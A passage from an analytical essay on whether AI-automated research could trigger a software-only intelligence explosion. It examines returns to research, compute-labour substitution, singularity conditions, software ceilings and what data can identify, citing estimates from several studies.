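| Better division of compute between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. A developer who had kept training with only 10^16 operations might have seen a total gain of about 20-fold.

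This complicates measuring the growth rate of A. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical world that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then enlarges them until 2025 without changing the algorithm. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold with scale, the usual method still records algorithmic progress of nearly 40% a year. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar comparison for increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network at a time. Efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but by 0% relative to ordinary Transformers. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.44 by the first comparison and 0 by the second. For a takeoff on fixed hardware, the relevant comparison is with current methods, because the company already has the Transformer.

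Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that A × T is the wrong form. The experiments show that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but its estimated size in 2023 is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way. But they ran no experiments on training data, and their study excludes reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

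Two papers model scale dependence in less extreme ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute. Its main estimates assume that better algorithms raise the whole line by the same amount, but an appendix considers the case where they also make it steeper, which would give companies with more compute a larger gain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. They note that this rules out a software-only singularity, so their model cannot test whether one is possible.

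Cunningham and colleagues also reply, in defence of fast takeoff, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more compute. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than they would ever have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they could work on getting more from small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast that research would progress. Slow past progress at small scale is weak evidence against it, because the best-funded researchers were mostly not working on small-scale training.

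Davidson and Houlden reduce r in two steps to allow for fixed hardware. They first lower it from 4 to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing. They then multiply it by 9/16, the ratio of two estimated doubling times for efficiency in image recognition, which gives 1.7. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, and OpenAI, which held the level of capability fixed, found 16 months.

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues could justify a larger reduction. On a log scale, a 20-fold gain is 37% of a 3,360-fold gain, which would lower r from 3 to about 1.1. That is probably too pessimistic, since 10^16 operations is less than a millionth of the compute they used to represent 2023. Still, adjusting for scale could be enough on its own to determine whether r is above 1.

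### Continuous growth and separate generations

The law of discovery describes A as growing continuously, at a rate proportional to a power of A once AI does the research. Ord replaces the power with an unspecified function:

change in A per year = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the time for every gain from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of any singularity:

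t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) stays positive, A reaches infinity at t* when this integral is finite and never does when it is infinite. For a power law, f(A) = A^(1+ε), the integral is finite for every ε above 0, however small, so power-law growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity.

This is not true of other functions, such as f(A) = A log A, for which the integral grows as log(log A) and has no upper limit. The solution is double-exponential growth, A₀^(e^t), without a singularity. Ord suggests that such a law could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that growth could easily be slower than this, because duplicated work or harder ideas would reduce it.

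Whether a model has a singularity is also a poor guide to how fast it grows. The table compares A log A with a power law with an exponent of 1.1, both starting at a continuously compounded growth rate of 100% a year.

| Years elapsed | Growth in A with exponent 1.1 | Growth in A with A log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 2 | 9.3-fold | about 600-fold |
| 3 | 35-fold | about 190 million-fold |
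| 4 | 165-fold | about 2 × 10^23-fold |
| 10 | infinite | finite |

For the first four years, the law without a singularity is much faster.

Ord's larger objection is that AI does not improve continuously. Developers have to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next. He therefore lets A change in steps, A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n), and gives each step a generation time τ_n (tau), the time taken to go around the feedback loop for the nth time. He then proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

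- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- A grows without bound as the number of generations increases.

If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into one year (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1). A therefore becomes infinite by the end of that year, even if each generation adds only 1 to it.

If the nth generation instead takes 1/n years, generation times still shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. Only a finite number of generations therefore occur before any given date, with about 12,000 in the first ten years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite at every date, however large the additions are. A's doubling time can also shrink towards zero without a singularity if every generation takes equally long but brings a larger improvement than the last.

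Any minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because the quick feedback loops, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. The length of the minimum matters more for a forecast than the absence of a singularity. If A doubles with each generation and no generation can take less than three months, A eventually grows 16-fold a year. With a minimum of one week, it eventually grows by a factor of about 4 × 10^15 a year.

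A computer simulation can introduce time steps that the modeller did not intend. If A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A², the exact solution reaches infinity at time 1. A simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 instead gives A = 6.1 at time 1 and continues beyond it. Modellers who use a continuous equation should check that shorter steps do not change the answer. If the steps represent real generations, their length is a parameter that needs evidence.

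Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the functional form, because both the integral and the sum of generation times depend on what happens at every later level of A. For example, if a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite. He still counts it as some evidence for an explosion if the elasticity of the change in A with respect to A is above 1, and as some evidence against if it is below 1. He recommends tracking how that elasticity changes, and suggests that regulators could require companies to report their generation times.

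### Adding a ceiling on software

Ord expects both a minimum generation time, which limits how fast A can grow, and a ceiling on A itself. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI shortens each generation, continue at a high constant rate once generations can get no shorter, and then slow as A approaches its ceiling. Physics, the current type of hardware, or the limits of neural networks as a method could set this ceiling, and the ceilings they imply could be many orders of magnitude apart.

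Davidson and Houlden build a ceiling into a model in which AI has just automated all AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and research effort is a Cobb-Douglas combination of labour and experimental compute. Their r already includes labour's weight α, so it equals αλ/β and its threshold is 1. With p = αλ, each doubling of software takes

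2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. To prevent a singularity, they subtract a fixed amount from r at every doubling, chosen so that r reaches 0 at the ceiling. The simulation advances one doubling at a time instead of one month at a time, so it can't step over a burst of rapid progress.

They draw random values from the ranges below.

| Parameter | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
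| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting value of r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median r of 1.2 comes from further reducing the earlier figure of 1.7, because developers' progress before full automation will bring software closer to its ceiling.

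Davidson and Houlden define a year of progress as a year at the recent pace from software and compute combined. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. In 57% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it makes at least ten. Within four months, the shares are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden warn that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

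The ceiling has little effect on the three-year result. An eightfold speed-up of software gives eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress, before any feedback. At the median values, the feedback adds little. Because r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, it drops below 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, where r₀ is its starting value. If r starts at 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way there. The table applies the paper's equations with p = 0.3 to two possible distances. Peak speed is relative to the pace just after full automation.

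| Starting r | Share of the distance covered before progress slows | Peak speed, ceiling 50 doublings away | Peak speed, ceiling 100 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 12 | about 140 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 49 | about 2,200 |

Doubling the distance to the upper limit roughly squares the acceleration. This makes little difference if r starts at 1.2 but a very large difference if r starts at 2.5 or more.

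The ceiling has much more influence on the ten-year result. Davidson and Houlden assume the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 16 years of progress away, so in 40% of the simulations fewer than ten years of progress remain and the result is impossible whatever the value of r. They conclude that progress over a year will not be 30 times as fast as it is now unless there is a major paradigm shift. This follows from their inputs, because no simulation has more than 16 years of progress left.

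Their estimate of the distance has two parts. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 computing operations. If training the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, and they widen this to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude. They then add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond human learning:

- The brain receives little data for its size. By analogy with language models, more data could make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient.
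- Better and more relevant data could add a factor of at least 9 and perhaps 3,000.
- Algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints could add a factor of 3 to 100.
- Copying the best of human variation, improving the basic learning algorithm and coordinating better could together add a factor of 27 to 3,000.

Multiplying the highest figures gives about 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They count each order of magnitude as a year of progress because effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They acknowledge that the part beyond human learning involves a fair amount of guesswork. The analogy with language models accounts for up to five of those orders of magnitude, and they note that the best balance of data and size could be completely different for a brain.

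They also tested two variants. In the first, developers have to use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, so that retraining keeps up with faster progress. This changed the results by at most two percentage points, but the variant lets training times shrink as far as necessary, so it doesn't test the effect of the minimum generation time that Ord expects. The second variant starts before full automation and lets AI's contribution grow gradually. It raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, presumably because it also moved the ceiling to between 9 and 19 years away and raised the median r to 1.7.

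The shape of the decline in r can matter as much as the ceiling's position. Davidson and Houlden say their straight-line decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling if further gains require huge experiments, or stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. Ord suggests another form, f(A) − f(A)²/K, where K is a large constant. The subtracted term is negligible until A gets close to its ceiling, so nearly all of the slowdown comes in the last few doublings.

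If r stayed constant until the end, with a ceiling 50 doublings away, the peak speed would rise from 1.2 to about 6 for a starting r of 1.2, and from 12 to about 500 for a starting r of 2.5. Data from today's AI research cannot easily distinguish these shapes, because they differ mainly at software levels nobody has reached.

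## Why the same history fits several forms

Even perfect records of past AI progress may not allow a modeller to choose between equations. Data identify a parameter if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would reveal its value. AI research has produced roughly steady growth so far, and steady growth leaves several of the parameters that govern a takeoff unidentified.

### What steady growth reveals

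On a balanced growth path, the push from rising research effort cancels the drag from harder ideas. If A grows at a rate g and effort at a rate n, this means

λn = βg, or λ/β = g/n

The data give n and g, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. A modeller can therefore calculate the ratio r = λ/β, but not λ and β separately.

Suppose A has tripled every year while research effort has grown 2.08-fold each year, which makes r equal to 1.5. If A and R both start at 1 and δ is 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), every pair of values in the table reproduces this history exactly, however long it lasts. Now suppose AI takes over all the research while compute stays fixed, AI labour is proportional to A, and progress starts at its old pace.

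| λ | β | Growth in A before progress is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 billion-fold | 8.2 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100,000-fold | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1,000-fold | 2.5 years |

Progress accelerates in all three cases because r is above 1, but at very different speeds. Tadepalli shows that in the task-based model, each 1% rise in A changes the growth rate by β(r − 1)% in the long run, where r is the lower of the efficiency and capability returns. Whether the growth rate rises or falls therefore depends only on r, but the size of the change also depends on β.

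Some other forecasts depend only on r, such as the growth rate that A eventually reaches when human research effort rises steadily. If effort doubles once and then returns to its old growth rate, A eventually ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been, or 2.8 times in the example. How soon it gets there depends on λ and β. Half of the gain, measured in doublings, arrives after 2.9 years in the first row and after 0.7 years in the last. Chan and colleagues describe a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half. This is a forecast of pace, so it requires a value for λ or β as well as their historical range for r.

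A sudden change in effort would distinguish the three rows. If effort jumped tenfold, the growth rate of A would immediately rise by a factor of 10^λ, which is 2 in the first row, 4 in the second and 10 in the third. Real records contain few such jumps, and small fluctuations are a weak substitute. According to a rule of thumb in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), if the logarithms of A and R have a correlation c, then N observations carry about as much information about λ and β separately as N(1 − c²) observations would if A and R were uncorrelated. In the US productivity data of Bloom and colleagues, c is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are equivalent to about three uncorrelated ones.

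Erdil and colleagues then fitted the law to these data, with random shocks added. They estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. They also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. Among the resamples with a positive λ, the median ratio r = λ/β was 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, so the ratio is estimated much more precisely than either λ or β.

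Even estimating r by dividing one growth rate by another assumes, without testing it, that research effort drives productivity. The equation λn = βg also holds if λ and β are both 0, in which case productivity grows steadily whatever researchers do and r is undefined. Six of the 100 resamples gave a negative λ, and a formal test could not reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research effort drives US productivity must believe it for reasons other than these data. There is good reason to believe that research effort drives progress in AI, since algorithms do not improve without someone working on them.

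### Why equal growth hides substitution

Steady growth in labour and experimental compute can completely hide the elasticity of substitution between them. Every CES function in the earlier section has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by the same number m multiplies research effort by m. Each term inside the brackets gains a factor of m^ρ, and raising the total to the power 1/ρ turns this into m, whatever the values of σ and the weight α.

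If labour and compute both triple every year for five years, research effort rises 3^5 = 243-fold under fixed proportions, Cobb-Douglas and every form in between. The forms give different results if compute stops growing after year 5 while labour continues to triple. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, effort stays at 243 under fixed proportions but keeps growing about 1.73-fold a year under Cobb-Douglas.

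| Year | Labour | Compute | Effort, σ = 0 | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 243 | 243 | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| 6 | 729 | 243 | 243 | 365 | 421 | 453 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 243 | 243 | 437 | 729 | 972 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 243 | 243 | 484 | 3,788 | about 16,700 |

All four functions fit the first five years equally well. Their outputs diverge in year 6, when compute stops growing, and a software-only takeoff model is meant to describe that situation.

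The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues comes close to this case, because research staff and experimental compute both triple each year in it. Any split of spending between the two then gives the same growth in effort, so their estimate of r is robust to the split, which nobody outside the companies can observe. For the same reason, the estimate contains no information about what would happen if AI labour outgrew experimental compute.

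### How far the inputs must diverge

In practice the two inputs never grow at exactly the same rate, so the useful question is how much divergence is enough. Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, replaced the CES function with an approximation that is accurate when σ is near 1 or when the input ratio has not moved far. For research effort it is

log R ≈ α log L + (1−α) log E + ½ρα(1−α) [log(E/L)]²

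The first two terms are the Cobb-Douglas function. The elasticity of substitution enters only through ρ in the last term, which is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the compute-to-labour ratio. Both inputs equal 1 at the starting date, so the ratio measures change since then. The last term is 0 if the ratio hasn't changed, and very small if it has changed only a little, because the logarithm is squared.

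The approximation shows how far the ratio must move before σ has a detectable effect. Suppose a modeller can measure research effort with an error of about 10%, and counts the effect as detectable once it is twice the error, or 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. Setting the last term to −0.2 and solving for the ratio gives the third column below. The fourth column repeats the calculation for an error of 30%. Both calculations use equal weights.

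| σ | ρ | Change in ratio needed, 10% error | Change in ratio needed, 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 3.5-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 7-fold | 28-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 17-fold | 134-fold |

The exact CES function requires slightly larger changes, up to a quarter more in the top right cell. Based on the growth rates quoted earlier, OpenAI's compute spending per employee has grown about 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, a 7-fold change takes about four years and a 134-fold change more than ten.

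These figures are optimistic because modellers can't observe research effort directly. They observe the growth of A, which responds to effort only in proportion to λ. If λ is 0.5, the same 10% error in the measured rate of progress can mask a difference in effort about twice as large, and the change needed to detect a σ of 0.7 rises from 7-fold to about 15-fold.

Economists had the same difficulty with the post-war American economy. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, reports a calculation by Richard Nelson for 1947 to 1960, when the capital stock grew about 3% a year faster than the labour force. Changing σ from 1 to 0.5 altered predicted annual growth by only 0.01 percentage points. That figure applies to growth from a single starting point, and the effect accumulates with the square of the elapsed time, but after 13 years it is still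 less than 2% of output.

Kmenta fitted the approximation to US data for the same years. He fixed the weight on capital at 0.519 in advance to avoid having to separate closely correlated inputs. His estimate of σ was 0.67, but two standard errors on either side cover values from about 0.4 to 1.6. He correctly reported that the results gave no evidence against Cobb-Douglas, but they also gave little evidence against strong complements or clear substitutes. A takeoff modeller who cites a good Cobb-Douglas fit should check how much the input ratio changed in the data.

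Nerlove disagreed with Nelson's suggestion that σ hardly matters for growth. It can matter a great deal over long periods, or when one input grows much faster than the other. He also noted that standard statistics may understate the gap between the inputs' growth rates if machines improve in quality faster than workers do. Counting chips would understate the growth of experimental compute in the same way.

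Kmenta's approximation is useful for interpreting historical data, but it should not be used in the takeoff model itself. When σ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour with fixed compute doubles research effort under the exact function. The approximation instead gives a fall to 8% of the starting level, because its squared term keeps growing after the true curve has flattened.

### Early automation and the last tasks

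In a task-based model, the last few tasks can determine whether research effort rises a thousandfold or a millionfold, but data from a period when people still do much of the work contain almost no information about those tasks. For example, one rule halves the share of research that only people can do each time AI's time horizon doubles. A second rule is the same except that 3% of the work always needs people. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed the human workforce divided by the square of the human-only share.

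| Doublings of the time horizon | Human-only share, no floor | Human-only share, 3% floor | Limit on effort, no floor | Limit on effort, 3% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51.5% | 4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 15.1% | 64 | 44 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 4,096 | 490 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.1% | about 1 million | about 1,000 |

The human-only shares under the two rules never differ by more than three percentage points, but the limits on effort eventually differ by a factor of 1,000. A survey that measured the automated share to within five points could never distinguish the two rules. Jones and Tonetti's three long-run futures for private business remain close to each other for decades for the same reason.

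The tail index k that Tadepalli uses is also uncertain, ranging from 0.52 to 1.87. After ten doublings of the time horizon, 2.7% of the original human-only work remains for people at the low value, and about 0.0002% at the high value. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which research tasks are likely to remain hard to automate, or on how strongly those tasks would constrain progress.

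The early data can still help estimate how fast the human-only share is falling now. With σ at 0.5, the limit on effort after three doublings is at most 64 under either rule, so a forecast that stops there depends only slightly on the last 3%.

### What more data would cure

A form can be hard to choose because the inputs varied too little or were measured badly, or because the rival forms differ only at levels nobody has reached. A modeller needs to know which problem applies, since each requires different evidence.

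Where variation is too small, more years of the same steady growth help very little. Modellers need data in which labour and compute move separately. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) addresses this problem by using a panel of many countries, which contains differences between places as well as over time. Data from only one country would make it difficult to separate the effect of input quantities on prices from the effect of technology that changes at the same time. AI companies could in principle form a similar panel, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the one existing attempt, by Whitfill and Wu, inconclusive.

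Experiments can create the missing variation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. Ho and Whitfill also argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that experiments are the best way to improve on the existing data and assumptions, which they consider less reliable than most people realise.

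Of Cunningham and colleagues' proposals, the easiest to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Under constant returns, the answer for doubling both is 2^λ, so it would reveal λ, which cannot be identified from steady growth. The other two answers contain information about σ. Under Cobb-Douglas, their product equals the answer for doubling both.

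Doubling is probably too small a change for this purpose, though. With λ = 1 and equal weights, doubling both inputs doubles progress, while the product of the separate answers for doubling each input alone is 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and 2.1 if σ is 2. Few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish these values. With tenfold increases, raising both inputs would raise progress tenfold, while the product would be 3.3 if σ is 0.5 and 19 if σ is 2. Managers would have less experience of such large changes, but even rough guesses could show the difference.

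**Bad measurement** is a different problem, because a longer series does not average out a systematic error. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year for pretraining alone, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole training process. If research effort tripled each year, r would be 1, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively. Another decade of data collected in the same ways would not resolve the disagreement.

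Measures of effort are no easier to agree on. In computer chess, an example from Erdil and colleagues, the input could be the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and a faster-growing input gives a lower estimate of r. If the chosen input tracks actual research poorly, as when a change in patent law alters the number of patents, the estimate of λ will be too low. For AI, employee numbers include people who do no research, and no existing price index suits a budget in which compute gets cheaper while wages do not.

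Better records would solve much of this problem. AI companies know how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute and how much they spent on each model, and they could publish these figures without running any experiments. The records would also need to be recent, because inputs can change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Modellers can therefore no longer make the convenient assumption that all inputs grow together, but they could learn about σ from such a large shift if they knew the amounts.

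Longer or more accurate historical records cannot help modellers choose between forms that differ only outside the observed range. The human-only shares in the previous table illustrate this, as does Ord's point that measurements over a limited range cannot establish a singularity. Experiments can extend the range somewhat. For example, a company could give a small team a thousand times its usual AI labour and no extra compute, creating an input ratio that the company as a whole has never had. The result would still apply only to that team, which can borrow discoveries from colleagues with more compute. For a ceiling on software or the last few research tasks, modellers have to rely on theory and show results for several forms.

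### Forms that history can already reject

History does exclude some combinations of form and parameters, such as Romer's law with a substantial λ. The growth rate that Erdil and colleagues report implies that US research effort rose nearly 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, but productivity growth did not rise comparably. With λ = 0.1, the predicted rise in productivity growth is only about 40%, which is much harder to exclude in noisy data.

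Strong complementarity between labour and raw compute also looks doubtful. A reader of the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple CES model, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose labour and compute once had equal weights and compute per researcher has since risen 1,000-fold. With σ at 0.5, another 1% of compute would now add only 0.001% to research effort, and companies would have little reason to buy more for experiments. With σ at 0.83, it would still add 0.2%. The argument depends on researchers using compute in the same way as before. If they have adopted new methods that need more compute, the weights would have changed and a low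 σ could still fit the history.

Davidson considered the objection weaker against the version of the model whose input is the number of near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown along with compute, so the number of these experiments per researcher has not risen in the same way, and the historical ratio is a much weaker test of that version.

The equations A × T and min(A, T) × T both fit the past record of steady growth, but in controlled experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found a scale dependence that counts against A × T. This finding does not establish the extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, because that would require experiments with much better algorithms and no increase in compute.

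## Estimating the form from data on AI research

Gundlach and colleagues tested how algorithms combine with training compute by training models of different sizes. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how researchers combine with experimental compute, so estimates come from data on company spending, staff numbers and paper counts.

### Substitution at four AI companies

Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for a cost-minimising company's ratio of compute to labour gives an equation with σ as its slope:

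log(E/L) = constant + σ log(w/p)

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If near-frontier experiments replace raw compute as the input, each experiment costs more as the company's largest models grow. The equation then gains a term for training compute, T:

log(E/L) = constant + σ log(w/p) + (1−σ) log T

Whitfill and Wu fitted both equations to 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They gave each company its own constant, so lasting differences in efficiency between companies do not affect the estimate of σ. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so L counts only people.

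The quality of the data varies a great deal.

- **Labour.** The headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and do not separate researchers from other staff.
- **Wages.** Financial statements cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job adverts, salary websites and news reports.
- **Price of compute.** They used the rental price per operation of the chips they thought each company was using.
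- **Training compute.** They added up public estimates for the models each company trained in a year. If a company released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- **Experimental compute.** They set this to one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The table shows their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets that allow for errors in the data.

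| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The main estimate makes the two inputs strong substitutes with raw compute, but close to perfect complements with near-frontier experiments. The σ estimate for near-frontier experiments is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is well within the margin of error of 0. Two standard errors above the estimate is 0.74, so the data do not rule out milder complementarity.

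The estimate for raw compute in the last row falls below 1, which contradicts Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in every check. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 300 times its starting level, whereas a σ of 2.58 implies no cap. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1, so it does not rule out Cobb-Douglas.

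Whitfill and Wu also checked for a bias that could arise if researchers became better at using compute. Companies would then pay researchers more and give them more compute, even if neither input could replace the other. To avoid this bias, they used only the variation in relative prices that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, which an AI company hardly influences. The estimates changed little, to 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. This method does not correct errors in the compute data, which are probably the larger problem.

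### Why the two estimates disagree

A hypothetical company shows how the same history can produce both answers. Each year it doubles its staff and quadruples both its training compute and its experiment compute, while wages rise 1.5-fold relative to the price of compute. Compute per researcher therefore doubles in response to the price change, so σ is log 2/log 1.5, or about 1.7.

The number of near-frontier experiments stays constant because training runs grow as fast as experimental compute. The number of researchers doubles, so experiments per researcher halve. Each experiment uses four times as much compute as the year before, so its price rises 2.7-fold relative to wages. On this measure, σ is log 2/log 2.7, or 0.7.

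In both calculations, the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. As long as raw compute gets cheaper relative to wages while experiments get more expensive, σ cannot be above 1 for both inputs or below 1 for both.

The result also depends on the ratio of experimental to training compute, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant. In the table, only this part of the example changes.

| Yearly change in the ratio of experimental to training compute | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
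|---|---|---|
| Rises by half | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| No change | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Falls by a quarter | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Falls by a third | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A steady fall of a third each year would reverse both conclusions. Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data.

Public estimates of the ratio conflict. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Whitfill and Wu used one to three for the same company and year. The two figures may define experiments differently, and a constant error in the ratio would not affect σ. But if public estimates for a single year differ 27-fold, outsiders are unlikely to know how the ratio changed over a decade.

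Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute (T) to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. This test is weak because they calculated experimental compute from training compute, so T is on both sides of the equation, and adding it will generally change the estimate even if raw compute is the right input. A better test would check the coefficient on log T, which should equal 1−σ, or 1.10 for their estimate of −0.10. Their tables do not give that coefficient.

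Errors in estimates of training compute can also affect σ. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not change σ, but an error that grew over time would exaggerate the growth of compute. In the example, if training compute had tripled each year instead of quadrupling, σ would equal 1 in both versions. Kaplan's remark concerns models released after Whitfill and Wu's data end, so it does not show that their figures contain such an error.

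### Borrowing σ from the wider economy

Some modellers take σ from other parts of the economy instead, as Epoch AI did with GATE's 0.61 and with the manufacturing estimate of 0.7. A borrowed value is justified only if inputs can replace each other in AI research in much the same way as in the sector it came from. The manufacturing figure could be too low, because researchers have more ways to save compute than factory workers have to save machines, or too high, because some ideas may need large experiments that thinking cannot replace.

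GATE's σ measures how easily one task's output can replace another's, not how easily compute can replace labour. Research tasks could be strong complements even if labour and compute are good substitutes within each task. A modeller who uses 0.61 for labour and experimental compute is therefore assuming both that a value for the wider economy applies to AI research and that a value for substitution between tasks applies to substitution between inputs.

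The AI data neither confirm nor reject the borrowed values. A σ of 0.7 is within two standard errors of Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate, and of their raw-compute estimate with adjusted prices, but far below their main estimate for raw compute. So 0.7 is easier to defend in a model based on near-frontier experiments. A modeller who uses it with raw compute needs to explain why AI companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper.

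### Estimating returns to research from few observations

The returns to research, r, are easier to estimate than σ. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods of estimating r, which differ in how much data they need.

| Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the growth rate of A by that of effort | Two average growth rates | Can mislead when λ is small |
| Regress the logarithm of A's growth rate on the logarithms of A and effort | Frequent observations, with A always rising | Cannot use years in which A stalls or falls |
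| Maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the data most probable | A long series | Depends on the assumed pattern of random shocks |
| Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the parameters | Very little | Prior beliefs matter a great deal when data are scarce |

The law of discovery has three unknown parameters (δ, λ and β), so a modeller needs the growth of A over at least three periods if there are no random shocks, and at least four with the simplest kind of shock. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, which rules out the regression, so Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood for that series.

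Erdil and colleagues also studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, because its developers have measured its strength repeatedly since 2013. They converted playing strength into algorithmic efficiency (A) using data on how much an engine's Elo rating improves when it runs faster, counting every 99 Elo points as one doubling of A. This gives a full time series, which is rare in software research.

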